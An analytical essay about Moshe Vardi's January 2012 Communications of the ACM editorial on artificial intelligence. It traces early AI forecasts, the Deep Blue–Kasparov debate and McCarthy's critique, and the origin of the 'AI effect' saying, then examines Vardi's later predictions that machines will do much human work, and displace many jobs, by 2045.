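# Moshe Vardi's 2012 editorial "Artificial Intelligence: Past and Future"

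## Predictions about thinking machines before 2012

"Artificial Intelligence: Past and Future" is a short editor's letter by the computer scientist Moshe Vardi, published in January 2012 in Communications of the ACM (CACM). CACM is the monthly magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional society for computing. Vardi, a logician at Rice University in Houston, had been the magazine's editor-in-chief since 2008. In the editorial, he looks back at what the founders of artificial intelligence expected and ahead to machines that match people and take over their work. It was timed to the centenary of the birth of Alan Turing, the British mathematician who asked whether machines could think. ACM (2012) expected hundreds of events around the world that year and held its own in San Francisco in June, with Vardi as one of the programme chairs. In January 2013, Vardi worried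 in Communications of the ACM's *Who Begat Computing* (2013) that the tributes had gone "from celebration to hagiography".

By 2012, people had been making forecasts about AI for about sixty years, and many of those forecasts included dates.

### Turing's fifty years

In "Computing Machinery and Intelligence," published in *Mind* in October 1950, Turing replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game. A person and a computer are in separate rooms. A questioner, communicating only by typed messages, can ask them anything and then has to decide which is the person. Turing called this the imitation game, but most people now call it the Turing test. French (2012), in *Moving Beyond the Turing Test*, describes it as an operational definition of machine intelligence that avoids the philosophical difficulty of defining thinking.

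*What Question Would Turing Pose Today?* (Grosz, 2012) quotes Turing's forecast for the imitation game. Turing believed that in about fifty years people would be able to program computers with a storage capacity of about 10^9 to play the game so well that an average questioner would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning.

Turing counted storage in binary digits, so 10^9 comes to about 125 megabytes. If questioners could not tell a machine from a person, they would be right half the time by guessing. At 70 per cent they still do clearly better than chance, and the machine fools them three times in ten. The conversation is also short, at five minutes, so Grosz reads the forecast as one of partial success on an easier test. Turing allowed far longer for success at the full game. In a 1952 discussion he thought it might take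 100 years or more, which means about 2052 at the earliest.

By 2000 computers had the storage Turing predicted, since an ordinary office machine had far more than 125 megabytes of disk space, but they could not converse as well as he expected. Grosz judged in 2012, the centenary of Turing's birth, that no machine had yet met his challenge, though chatbots have since made that open to question. She read Turing as thinking that more storage, perhaps more speed and some years of programming would be enough, when in fact several fields still had a lot of intellectual work to do.

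A second forecast in the same paper was more accurate. Turing wrote that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted, and Grosz thinks this came true. But this forecast was about how people talk, and people can call a phone smart without establishing what it can do.

### Ten years for a chess champion

Turing was unsure where builders of such machines should start. He noted that many people favoured chess, while others would give a machine good sense organs and teach it English, and he thought both approaches were worth trying. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two American pioneers of AI, set the field's best-known deadline in a prediction about chess.

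Simon and Newell made the prediction in a 1957 talk, which they wrote together and Simon delivered. The journal *Operations Research* published it early in 1958, and the blog Conversable Economist reproduces long passages. The talk distinguished well-structured problems, which people can state in numbers and solve by a known procedure, from most of the problems executives face. Someone drafting a sick-leave policy, for example, "is searching for words, not numbers", and no algorithm can find them. Simon and Newell thought they could now begin to tackle such problems with heuristic programs, which use rules of thumb where no systematic method is practical. With their colleague J. C. Shaw, they had written one that discovered proofs of mathematical theorems. Other programs played a fair game of checkers or composed music using Palestrina's counterpoint. Simon warned the audience that successful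 examples were "still very few".

He then made four predictions for the next ten years. A computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing. A computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem, and one would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of qualitative statements. He also predicted that machines would come to handle as wide a range of problems as people had applied their minds to, but he gave no date for this except a "visible future".

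The chess prediction is the easiest of the four to check. In their 1957 talk, Simon and Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in 1997, thirty years after their deadline.

"A computer will be champion by 1967" contains two claims, that a computer will become champion and that it will do so by 1967. The missed deadline disproved the second claim but was much weaker evidence against the first. A sceptic in 1990 could have pointed to thirty-three years without a computer champion, yet one emerged seven years later.

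The missed date still weakens the first claim somewhat. Simon and Newell judged how much work remained from a handful of early programs and the speed of recent research, and the miss shows that this was a poor method. If those programs were the main reason to believe in machines with the full range of a human mind, that belief loses support too. The eventual win at chess does not restore that support. Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, quotes a history of the field which says its first researchers believed that whoever got to the essence of great chess playing would have got to the core of human intellect. But Deep Blue won with vastly more computing power than anyone had in 1957, and it could not do other intellectual work, such as drafting a sick-leave policy.

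Other early forecasters also expected thinking machines too soon. The British mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would take over the hardest problems of science by about 1978. By 1970 he had moved the date back sixteen years, expecting an "ultraintelligent machine" around 1994, give or take ten years. Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, wrote in 1967 that "within a generation" people would substantially solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence.

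Not everybody in computing believed this. Muehlhauser, who reviewed the original texts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, found that later writers often exaggerate the hype. The most extreme quotation of the period, in which Minsky promises a machine with average human intelligence "in from three to eight years", comes from an error-filled 1970 article in *Life* magazine, and Minsky denied having said it. In a 1972 survey of sixty-seven British and American computer scientists in or near the field, 27 per cent expected adult human-level intelligence in computers within 20 years, 32 per cent in 20 to 50 years, and 42 per cent in more than 50 years.

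Some people had doubts from the start. At a panel in 1961, John Pierce of Bell Labs listened to Minsky's bets about what computers would eventually do and asked, "how long do we have to wait? Will I live so long?" The question was fair, because a forecast without a date can't be proved wrong and so is not much help to someone who has to plan.

### The AI winters

An AI winter is a period in which funding for AI and confidence in it fall because researchers have not delivered what they promised. Researchers themselves introduced the term as a warning. In 1984, Drew McDermott, who moderated a panel of senior AI scientists, told colleagues that expectations were perhaps too high and that the field had to discipline itself to prevent an "AI Winter". Companies were then buying expert systems, programs that apply the rules a human specialist would use to one narrow task, and according to Muehlhauser's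 sources the industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. The slump McDermott had feared followed at the end of the decade.

Many histories date an earlier AI winter to around 1973. The American defence research agency DARPA cut its spending on AI, and the British government, after a critical report by the mathematician James Lighthill, ended support for AI research at all but two universities. The historian Thomas Haigh disputes this account in a 2023 CACM column, *There Was No "First AI Winter"*, arguing that AI kept growing as a research field through the 1970s. Some older testimony supports his view. The AI researcher Nils Nilsson, whose history Muehlhauser quotes, called roughly 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes", and Danny Hillis remembered the AI laboratory at MIT in 1974 as being in "explosive growth".

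Part of this dispute is about what to measure, since the field could grow while its members largely stopped predicting when human-level machines would arrive. Haigh has a strong case on money and the number of researchers, at least outside Britain, but confidence in human-level machines clearly did change. Muehlhauser found that few experts after about 1973 discussed such machines as a medium-term possibility, and the collection of forecasts he examined contains only three individual predictions of them published between 1971 and 1992.

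### "Any work a man can do"

Writers date Simon's most famous sentence, a prediction about work, to three different years. In a talk abstract posted by the University of Nottingham, Vardi dates it to 1956 and quotes it as "machines will be capable… of doing any work a man can do". AGIRecord's *Herbert A. Simon*, an entry in an online tracker of AI forecasts, dates it to 1965 and credits Simon's *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965). Muehlhauser dates it to 1960 and quotes the surrounding passage at length, which makes 1960 the best-supported year. The 1965 date would make sense if the book reprinted an earlier text. The 1956 date has no similar explanation and looks like a mistake.

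Vardi quotes Simon's sentence with an ellipsis in place of the words "within twenty years", and this omission matters more than the year. The full sentence set a deadline of 1980, and the prediction failed. The shortened version leaves only the direction of Simon's prediction, which Vardi writes in his abstract that Simon may have been right about.

In the rest of the passage, Simon wrote that "technologically" machines would be capable of any work within twenty years. But "economically", people would keep their greatest advantage in jobs that require flexible handling of rough surroundings, in some kinds of problem solving, and in face-to-face services. Simon was making both a capability claim, about what machines will be able to do, and a displacement claim, about how many people will lose work as a result. The displacement claim does not follow from the capability claim alone. The outcome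 people usually fear is technological unemployment, which is lasting joblessness caused by machines replacing labour faster than new work appears.

Simon kept the two apart because of comparative advantage, a principle that economists take from David Ricardo. Suppose a machine can process 100 invoices or repair 10 pumps in an hour, while a person can process 10 invoices or repair 5 pumps. The machine is better at both, but in the time it takes to repair a pump it could process 10 invoices, while the person could process only 2. The firm therefore gets the most done if the machine handles invoices and the person repairs pumps. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Principle of Comparative Advantage*, citing Simon's 1965 book, calls this the standard rebuttal to the fear that machines will replace people, since both can be fully employed whatever their relative productivity.

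The rebuttal is incomplete because it explains who does which job but not what the job pays. It also assumes that machine time is scarce. In the example, a machine repairs pumps twice as fast as a person, so once an hour of machine time costs less than two hours of wages, the firm does better to buy a second machine, unless the person accepts lower pay. The principle does not predict how cheap machines will become, or how quickly.

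Langlois (2002), however, argued in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* that the economic predictions in a 1960 essay by Simon had held up "remarkably well", unlike his better-known ones about AI. In the essay, which tried to picture the corporation of 1985, Simon expected people to keep their advantage over machines in flexible problem solving, in using their senses and hands, and even in using their legs on rough terrain. The economist David Autor later made a similar case in *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs*, arguing that computers replace workers in routine, rule-based tasks but make them more valuable in jobs that need problem solving, adaptability or creativity.

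Some predictions that machines would displace workers have also missed their dates. *The Population Boon* (*The American Interest*, 2012) recounts a letter of 13 August 1949 in which the MIT mathematician Norbert Wiener warned Walter Reuther, president of the United Auto Workers, that automatic car assembly lines would bring "disastrous" unemployment within a decade or two. In 1969, two decades later, unemployment in the United States was about 3.5 per cent.

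## What the January 2012 editorial argued

Vardi opened his editorial in Communications of the ACM with the May 1997 rematch between Deep Blue and Garry Kasparov, which had settled Simon and Newell's chess prediction. He called it the most dramatic chess match of the century. Many people considered the machine's win a triumph for artificial intelligence, he wrote, but John McCarthy "was rather dismissive of this accomplishment".

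McCarthy's opinion mattered because he had coined the term "artificial intelligence". He introduced it in a 1955 proposal for a summer conference at Dartmouth College, according to Stanford Engineering's *Stanford's John McCarthy, seminal figure of artificial intelligence is dead at 84*, and later directed Stanford's AI laboratory for fifteen years. He died on 24 October 2011, about ten weeks before the editorial came out.

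### Deep Blue and McCarthy's objection

Kasparov beat an earlier version of Deep Blue 4–2 in 1996. ACM had started that series, and the rematch in New York also took place under its auspices. Deep Blue won the rematch 3½–2½. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997*, Kasparov resigned the second game in a position that may have been a draw. If he had drawn it and the other results had stayed the same, the match would have ended 3–3.

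Deep Blue chose its moves mostly by search. It looked ahead through possible moves and replies, scored the positions it reached by rules of thumb, and picked the move that left it best off if Kasparov replied as well as he could. A shortcut called alpha-beta pruning let it skip lines of play that could not change the choice. Korf pointed out in *Does Deep-Blue use AI?* that programmers had worked out all of these ideas by the end of the 1950s. Deep Blue's speed was new, at about 200 million positions a second.

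In *AI as Sport*, a book review that *Science* published less than a month after the match, McCarthy (1997) called the win the culmination of a 22-year engineering effort and "a major sporting event", but he thought much less of it as science. He wrote that chess at this level needed many millions of times as much computing as a human player does, and he took that as a measure of how poorly researchers understood the principles of intelligence.

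He also thought pursuing tournament wins had done damage. In 1965 the Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod had called chess the *Drosophila* of artificial intelligence, after the fruit fly that geneticists study because it is simple and breeds fast. McCarthy replied that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent the years since 1910 breeding flies to race. They would have learned something, but mainly they would have "very fast fruit flies".

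McCarthy's evidence was the human methods that chess programmers had given up or never mastered. People look only at promising moves. Early programs did this too, but they sometimes threw out good moves, and around 1969 programmers found that examining every move worked better. McCarthy added in a footnote that he had since heard that Deep Blue did some selecting deep in its search. One early Soviet program could set a move aside because a similar move had failed in a similar position. Programmers dropped this too, and McCarthy complained that the programs of 1997 spent most of their time rejecting the same moves millions of times each. People also split the board into parts, such as the king's side and the queen's side, and study each part before considering how they interact, while chess programs looked only at the whole board.

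Computing power could make up for all this in chess because a chess position offers only about 40 moves. Looking four moves ahead gives about 2.6 million sequences, which a machine with Deep Blue's speed could search in about a hundredth of a second. In Go, the first player has 361 possible moves. Looking four moves ahead gives almost 17 billion sequences, which would take the same machine nearly a minute and a half, and the gap between the games grows with each further move. Go programs were still weak in 1997, and McCarthy thought they would stay weak until somebody worked out how to make computers divide the board into parts. He also imagined chess on a board 8 squares by 32. He thought people would play it almost as well as ordinary chess, while programs built on the principles of the day would be unable to search deeply.

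McCarthy supported computer chess. In 1966 he organised four simultaneous games by telegraph between his program and a Russian one, and his program lost two and drew two. In 1968 he accepted the chess master David Levy's bet that no computer would beat Levy within ten years, and lost. In 1997 he still wanted chess to be a fruit fly for AI research again. He proposed tournaments with severe limits on computation, perhaps one second per move on identical personal computers, so that the programs with better ideas would win.

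Other critics were harder on Deep Blue than McCarthy was, denying that it had any intelligence because it searched "blindly" through millions of moves without understanding chess. Drew McDermott, who had warned his colleagues in 1984 about an AI winter, answered them that May in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (McDermott, 1997). He argued that any real explanation of intelligence has to build it out of smaller pieces of behaviour that are not themselves intelligent. A brain presumably works because billions of neurons each carry out hundreds of tiny operations a second, none of which is intelligent. So if anyone builds a truly intelligent computer, its computations will look just as blind as Deep Blue's.

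McDermott's example was a grandmaster whose skill comes mostly from comparing the position on the board with 10,000 positions studied earlier. The right one "just occurs" to the grandmaster, and we call that insight. If a computer did the same thing, we could watch it go through all 10,000 one by one, and we would be less impressed, even though the result would be the same.

This also casts doubt on McCarthy's figure. The claim that Deep Blue did millions of times as much computing as a person depends on knowing how much a person does, and McDermott asked people who were sure about this, "How do you know?" Players can report only the moves they are aware of considering. McDermott roughly estimated that a brain carries out at least 100 billion small operations a second, so the gap with Deep Blue might be small or nonexistent. McCarthy's point about waste still holds, because a program that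 rejects the same move millions of times is inefficient no matter how much computing a brain does.

McDermott did not think Deep Blue was intelligent either, or at most "a little bit", because its abilities were so narrow. It could win a game of chess but could not recognise a chess piece, pick one up or talk about the game it had just won. This is a more serious objection than blindness for anyone who wants to draw conclusions about machines in general. The founders had hoped that chess would lead them to the core of human intellect, but Deep Blue's builders won without finding general principles they could apply elsewhere.

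Herbert Simon, who had waited forty years for this result, was more hopeful. CACM marked the match in August 1997 with a set of articles, *The Implications of Deep Blue vs Kasparov* (Seirawan, Simon and Munakata, 1997). In their article, Simon and Toshinori Munakata expected Deep Blue to lead to powerful applications.

### "As soon as it works, no one calls it AI"

IBM said in the FAQ on the match website that Deep Blue did not use artificial intelligence. This astonished Korf, a computer scientist at UCLA. Chess was one of the original problems of AI, and he wrote that if any technique deserved to be called AI, it was the kind of search that Deep Blue used.

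The AI effect is the habit of no longer calling a task "intelligence" once a machine can do it. Korf had a more ordinary explanation for IBM's answer, even though the answer looks like an example of this effect. AI had a bad name, partly because researchers had been promising a chess champion within ten years almost continuously since about 1960, and IBM was using the match as marketing. People who worked on expert systems, computer vision or speech had a similar motive when they set up their own conferences and journals and stopped describing themselves as AI researchers. The field can lose its successes this way even if nobody changes their mind about what intelligence is. If the successful specialties leave, Korf wrote, the field "is left only with its failures" and with new areas that have yet to prove themselves.

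The best-known statement of the AI effect is the remark "As soon as it works, no one calls it AI any more", which people usually credit to McCarthy. The evidence that he said it comes from one witness, Bertrand Meyer, a software engineering researcher who had taken McCarthy's course on the programming language Lisp at Stanford. In *John McCarthy*, an obituary from the end of October 2011, Meyer wrote that he had heard McCarthy describe the phenomenon. Meyer's example was garbage collection, in which a computer automatically finds and reuses memory that a program no longer needs. He wrote that it was once advanced AI and is now "just an algorithm" that keeps a smartphone from freezing.

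The idea is much older than the obituary. O'Toole (2024), in *Quote*, followed it back through forty years of variants:

- In 1971 Donald Michie credited Bertram Raphael with saying that AI is a collective name for problems "we do not yet know how to solve properly by computer".
- In 1979 Douglas Hofstadter credited Larry Tesler with the line "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet". The same year, Pamela McCorduck described a chorus of critics who greeted each new success by saying that it was not thinking.
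- In 1982 anonymous versions were going round, including "If it's useful, it isn't AI" and "If you can understand how it works, it isn't AI".
- By 1984 there was "If it works, it isn't AI", which is very nearly the McCarthy version. Someone credited it to Edward Feigenbaum in 1988.

O'Toole found nobody who linked the saying to McCarthy before Meyer did. McCarthy may well have said it, since Meyer knew him and had no obvious reason to make it up, but he would have been repeating a saying that had been common in the field for decades.

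Vardi's editorial did a lot to attach the saying to McCarthy. O'Toole found it in three widely read books, Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), Melanie Mitchell's *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans* (2019) and Mustafa Suleyman's *The Coming Wave* (2023). All three cite Vardi's editorial for it, so they are not independent evidence that McCarthy said it. Meyer had first published his obituary of McCarthy on his ACM blog about two months before the editorial appeared in ACM's magazine, and Vardi may have found the saying there.

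I don't think McCarthy's own review is an example of the AI effect he complained about, though it might look like one because a machine had finally won at chess and he promptly said that it did not amount to much. He never said that chess had stopped being a problem for AI, and he described a program that would have impressed him, one that played at champion level with far less computation. People who show the AI effect do not usually name in advance a test that a machine could pass.

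### From past progress to parity

From the founders' expectations, Vardi moved on to machines that match people. He spelled out how one might get from the one to the other in a separate text, the undated talk abstract on the University of Nottingham site. He concedes there that AI turned out to be much harder than its pioneers believed. But he thinks that its "inexorable progress over the past 50 years" suggests that Simon may have been right. As premises and a conclusion:

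1. The pioneers expected machines to match people soon, and they underestimated the difficulty.
2. AI has nevertheless kept advancing for fifty years.
3. So machines may eventually be able to do almost any work that people can do.

The abstract ends with the question of what people will do in that case. The editorial also needs a step like this to move from the past to the future, however it is worded.

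The AI effect helps support the claim that AI has kept advancing. If people stop counting each success as AI once it works, the field will seem to have made no progress, and counting garbage collection, chess and speech recognition again gives a fairer picture. But these are still separate tasks. Adding more tasks strengthens the evidence for general ability only if they are varied or if methods carry over between them, and Deep Blue's search did not carry over even to Go.

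Steady progress is also limited as evidence because it does not show where the progress will end. If machines close half of the remaining gap with people every ten years, they will have closed 97 per cent of it after fifty years, but they will never close it completely. If they instead close a tenth of the original gap every ten years, they will be only halfway after fifty years but will draw level after a hundred. Someone who knows only that progress has never stopped can't tell which case is true. The gap is also not really a single number, because a machine can be much better than people at chess but much worse at physically moving the pieces.

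McCarthy's complaint about computing power is also relevant here. Researchers tend to solve first the problems that suit the methods they have. If computers won at chess because the game happened to suit fast search, the win was weak evidence about problems that don't suit it. The same is true of any series of successes with one method, until the method also works on a quite different problem.

The 1955 Dartmouth proposal offers a better reason than trends to expect parity. In it, McCarthy conjectured that people could in principle describe every feature of intelligence so precisely that a machine could simulate it. McDermott's picture of the brain, in which many simple operations add up to thought, supports the same conclusion. If they are right, nothing rules out a machine that can do everything a person can, and fifty years of progress at least shows that researchers can make some headway.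 This makes Vardi's cautious claim that Simon "may have been right" reasonable, but it doesn't establish when parity will come. Even experts struggle to predict dates on narrow questions. After Kasparov won in 1996, McDermott told his students that computers would need many years to challenge the best human players, and he was proved wrong within about a year.

### Schaefer's letter

In March 2012, CACM printed a reply from Robert Schaefer, a reader from Westford, Massachusetts. In *From Syntax to Semantics for AI*, Schaefer (2012) argued that AI would not replace human reasoning in the near future, because programs only follow rules. He asked who decides which problems to solve, who makes the rules for solving them, and who devises the tests for whether a solution is valid. He thought anyone who could answer that might begin to address "whether the future still needs computer scientists".

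He described this as the difference between syntax, which is logic, and semantics, which is the "why", the making of the rules. He compared intelligence to the sand in which a founder casts an object, and AI to the object left when the sand is gone. In this comparison, the finished program is evidence that somebody intelligent was once involved.

Schaefer also quoted McCarthy's remark about AI that works. Meyer had used it to complain that AI gets too little credit, but Schaefer thought it was correct because, in his view, a working program is just an algorithm and the intelligence was in the people who wrote it.

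McDermott's argument from 1997 is a good answer to the claim about rules. We can't tell what a whole program can do from the fact that each step follows a rule, just as we can't tell what a brain can do from the simplicity of a neuron. Programs could also make some of their own rules long before 2012. In the 1950s Arthur Samuel wrote a checkers program that adjusted how it scored positions as it gained experience, so some of its later rules were not ones he had written. But Samuel still chose the game and decided what counted as winning, and Schaefer's questions about who picks the problem and who sets the test are good ones.

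Schaefer's conclusion also does not fit his reasons well. If rule-following can never amount to reasoning, machines will not replace human reasoning in the distant future either, and the word "near" is unnecessary. If the obstacle is only that nobody yet knows how to make machines choose problems and tests, it is a research problem, and he gives no reason to think it will last. He admits that what disappears when a "why" becomes a "what" is "as yet undefined", which makes it hard to say whether a machine has it.

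Even if Schaefer is right about reasoning, people could still lose their jobs. Most employees do not decide which problems their employer should solve. A clerk who processes invoices follows rules somebody else wrote, and somebody else checks the results. If one manager can set the rules and the tests for machines that do the work of fifty clerks, the work still depends on human reasoning, but the firm may no longer need the clerks.

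## From the editorial to a forecast about jobs, 2012 to 2016

In October 2012, nine months after the editorial, Vardi wrote about jobs for a general audience in *The Consequences of Machine Intelligence*, an essay in *The Atlantic*. In *A World Without Work*, an interview with the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, he recalls that the magazine commissioned an article about Turing and that his draft came to jobs only at the end. The editor thought the Turing material "isn't so great" but found "the stuff about jobs" very interesting, and asked him to focus on that. The essay got 50,000 hits in three months, while Vardi's academic work had taken about 37 years to collect 37,000 citations. A click takes much less effort than a citation, but Vardi concluded that people cared deeply about the issue, and he began to spend more and more time on it.

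### The year 2045

Vardi took the essay's main question from Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer maker Sun Microsystems. In 2000 Joy had published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in *Wired*, warning that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology threatened to make humans "an endangered species". In a passage quoted in *The new Luddites* (2014), Joy asked whether people shouldn't "proceed with great caution" if their own extinction was a possible outcome. Vardi turned this into a question about employment, asking what people will do if machines can do almost any work that people can do. Joy's remedy was to stop pursuing some kinds of knowledge, but Vardi was "not sure" he was "ready to go that far".

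Vardi cited *Race Against the Machine* (2011) as evidence that machines were already affecting jobs. In it, Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee of MIT argued that faster innovation was leaving many types of workers behind. Elsewhere they held computer technology largely responsible for ten to fifteen years of sluggish job growth, as *How Technology Is Destroying Jobs* (Rotman, 2013) reported. Vardi wrote only that technology was "at least a major factor" in the recent loss of millions of jobs. Even that was hard to establish in 2012, because the United States was coming out of its deepest recession since the 1930s, and a recession that deep destroys millions of jobs regardless of technology.

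People often told Vardi that technology had been destroying jobs since the Industrial Revolution and that new ones had always appeared. He replied that nineteenth-century machines competed with human brawn, whereas machines now compete with the human brain, and robots combine the two. This oversimplifies the history, since a power loom replaced a weaver's skill as well as muscle. Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell, later made the point better in Selman, Vardi and Wallach's *Science AMA Series* (2016), a public Q&A on Reddit. Selman wrote that when machines became stronger and faster than people, people moved to work that used their minds. If machines match human minds too, it isn't clear what other ability people could turn to.

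Vardi forecast in the essay that by 2045 machines would be able to do at least "a very significant fraction" of human work, and perhaps all of it. He did not explain how he arrived at the year. The futurist Ray Kurzweil had chosen the same year for the "singularity", an explosion of machine intelligence. Vardi mentioned this near the start of the essay, though he described believers in the singularity as "not quite in the mainstream".

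The forecast is about what machines will be able to do, and the essay doesn't estimate how many people would be out of work in 2045. The press soon turned the forecast into a claim about job losses. In May 2013, Techdirt's *Rice University Professor Skynet's Gonna Take Ur Jerbs* jokingly summarized it as "you won't have a job any longer" around 2045.

Vardi repeated the 2045 forecast in September 2015, in Communications of the ACM's *The Future of Work*. He did so again in February 2016, in the abstract of a talk to the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), AAAS's *Smart Robots and Their Impact on Employment* (2016). The year stayed the same, but he became less sure that fifty years of progress in AI had proved Herbert Simon right about machines doing "any work a man can do":

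| Text | On Simon | What machines will be able to do by 2045 |
|---|---|---|
| *The Consequences of Machine Intelligence*, October 2012 | "was right" | "if not any work that humans can do, then a very significant fraction" |
| Communications of the ACM, September 2015 | "was probably right" | "much of the work that humans can do" |
| AAAS abstract, February 2016 | "may have been right" | "a very significant fraction of the work that humans can do" |

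Vardi introduced all three forecasts as opinions, with "I do believe", and gave no probabilities. He also didn't say what share of work counts as "much" or "very significant", so people in 2045 could agree about everything machines can do and still disagree about whether he was right.

### When people will stop driving

Vardi made a more precise forecast about driving in January 2013, in Cherry's *The Job Market of 2045*, an interview for the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*. He expected much of the driving that people do for a living to be automated within two decades, and he thought that in another generation it would be "quaint" to talk about driving your own car. He was less certain about which professions would survive, saying "it's really hard to say", but he thought jobs that depend on human contact were the safest. He gave sales as an example, saying that robots that make cold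 calls and persuade people to buy something were very far off.

By September 2015 Vardi believed that in 30 years it would be "quaint, perhaps even illegal" for people to drive on public roads. He pointed out in Communications of the ACM that economists had argued in 2004 that driving was unlikely to be automated soon, and that a year later a Stanford vehicle drove itself more than 100 miles along a desert trail. This is a good example of experts underestimating machines, although driving on a desert trail is very different from driving on a city street.

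In the Reddit session of February 2016, Vardi dropped the "perhaps". He expected human driving to become illegal in developed countries in the next 25 to 35 years (2041 to 2051), and later elsewhere. He compared cars to horses, which people can no longer ride in downtown Houston. In the ASME interview, from about the same time, he said driverless cars were coming "in the next 10 years". The two forecasts are compatible because a company can put a driverless car on the road decades before a legislature bans human driving, and a ban depends on voters as well as engineers. Wendell Wallach, a Yale ethicist who took part in the session, thought that proposing such a ban in the United States would cause more tension than restrictions on buying guns.

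### Half of whom?

Vardi spoke at the AAAS meeting in Washington on Sunday 14 February 2016. The day before, Rice University issued a press release, *When machines can do any job, what will humans do?* (2016), which went further than his abstract. According to the release, Vardi expects machines to be capable of "almost any job" within 30 years, whereas the abstract refers to "a very significant fraction" of work. It also includes the question "Can the global economy adapt to greater than 50 percent unemployment?", though the abstract gives no unemployment figure.

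The question in the press release has no date, and asking whether an economy could adapt to something is not the same as predicting that it will happen. The news agency AFP reported it as a question, and Santini (2016), in *Intelligent robots threaten millions of jobs*, added that Vardi thought there would always be some need for human work. Headline writers were less careful and combined the 50 per cent with the 30 years. IBTimes UK published *Robots and AI may take 50% human jobs by 2045, says expert*, and TechRadar dropped even the "may" in *AI will take the jobs of half the world's population by 2045*. Taken literally, TechRadar's version is impossible, because so many people are children or retired that less than half the world's population has a job.

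Some of this did come from Vardi. According to GeekWire, a technology news site that covered the meeting, he said that half of the world's population may not have a job within 30 years. This claim about displacement includes a date, though it is hedged and survives only in a reporter's paraphrase. GeekWire also explained that Vardi was thinking of labour force participation, the share of people who have a job or are looking for one, rather than the official unemployment rate, which counts only people who are looking for work.

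The choice of measure greatly changes how many jobs would have to be lost. By GeekWire's figures, participation in the United States was 62.4 per cent and unemployment just below 5 per cent, so about 59 of every 100 people in the relevant population had jobs. For half of the 100 to be without a job, 9 of those 59 people would have to lose theirs. For half of the labour force to be unemployed in the usual sense, 28 would have to, about three times as many. The smaller loss would still be a serious social problem, but the phrase "greater than 50 percent unemployment", which came from Vardi's own university, is a misleading description of it.

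### From capable machines to lost jobs

Even if machines can do much of people's work by 2045, mass joblessness would follow only under three more conditions. The machines must be cheaper for employers than people are. They must take over whole jobs, or enough of each job that firms need far fewer workers. And new work must appear too slowly to make up for the losses.

The economist David Autor was a serious critic of the capability claim itself. In 2014 he presented a paper on "Polanyi's Paradox", the problem that people know how to do many things they can't explain. You can recognise a friend's face without being able to state the rules you use, so a programmer can't write those rules into a machine. In a February 2015 column in Communications of the ACM, Vardi accepted this and concluded that machines were unlikely to displace much human labour in the next ten years or so. But he noted,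 as Autor had, that computer scientists were trying to get round the problem with machines that learn from examples, and he thought it risky to bet against major advances over 50 years. "My own bet is on disruption rather than on equilibrium and adjustment," he wrote. This was a good reply to Autor on what machines could eventually do, but it left open what would happen to employment.

Vardi himself gave the best counterexample on cost. At a June 2016 conference in New York, reported in Communications of the ACM, he said that clearing restaurant tables would be very expensive to automate because it takes so much dexterity and awareness of one's surroundings, while a busboy earns the minimum wage. The most highly skilled work is also hard to automate, so automation mainly replaces routine jobs in the middle. Economists call this job polarization, and Autor had found it in the United States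 and 16 EU countries. Vardi said that there was growth at both ends of the labour market and that displaced drivers would probably have to move down to worse-paid work. Such workers would be poorer but still employed, so polarization is evidence for a different problem from mass unemployment.

Autor's other objection, from 2015, was that a job consists of several tasks, and a machine may take over only some of them. Brynjolfsson made a similar point at an AI conference in February 2016, according to TechRepublic's *High-powered panel tackles the big question* (2016). He cited a McKinsey study in which 60 per cent of jobs could be automated at least in part, but only 5 per cent completely.

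Vardi said that about 10 per cent of American jobs involve operating a vehicle and that most of these, about 10 million jobs, would disappear. The mix of jobs in this group weakens his figures. Only about 4 million of these workers were professional drivers. The rest drove for a significant part of their work but also had other tasks that a self-driving vehicle would not do, such as a plumber's repairs.

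Partial automation can still eliminate jobs. Suppose 100 clerks spend 60 per cent of their time on work that a machine takes over. With the same amount of business, the firm then needs only 40 clerks. It needs all 100 only if lower prices bring in two and a half times as much business. Vardi said in the Reddit session that technology "eats jobs from the inside out", and American manufacturing was a real example. Its output was at a record high in 2016, while employment was back to roughly its 1947 level. Demand for factory goods had grown, but not enough to prevent job losses.

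The disagreement is then about whether new work will appear elsewhere. In the past it always had, eventually, and most economists expected this to continue. At the February panel Vardi called new jobs "a vacuous promise", but he told ASME that "no one really knows" whether technology creates new jobs by economic law or whether this is a trend that will end. The ASME answer is easier to defend. He expanded on it in April 2016 in *Are robots taking our jobs?*, published in The Conversation, comparing the economy to a pan of water that only gets hotter until it suddenly boils. *The Guardian* ran the piece under a more confident headline, *Are robots going to steal your job? Probably*.

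The boiling water shows that a long trend can end, and it gives no reason to think this one will. Vardi was also selective about trends. He distrusted two centuries of new jobs as a guide to the future but relied on fifty years of progress in AI. To treat them differently he needed some independent reason to think that this time is different, and he gave three in an article based on his December 2015 talk at Oxford, published by Plus Magazine:

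- **The great decoupling.** From the 1950s to about 1980, American productivity, economic output, employment and family income rose together. After that, productivity and output kept rising while private employment and median income flattened. This shows that growth no longer helped everyone, but it doesn't show that machines were the cause, and weaker unions or foreign competition could have had similar effects. Vardi's answer on trade was that China had been losing manufacturing jobs as well.
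- **Few jobs in new industries.** In 2010 only 0.5 per cent of American workers were in industries that had not existed in 2000. This leaves out new jobs in old industries, such as an extra nurse in a hospital.
- **The fate of horses.** A horse in 1900 could have reasoned that new technology always brings new jobs for horses, but their employment peaked in 1915. Horses did a narrow range of work, and engines could do nearly all of it. People can do far more, so the comparison works only if machines come to match most of that range, which is the capability claim again.

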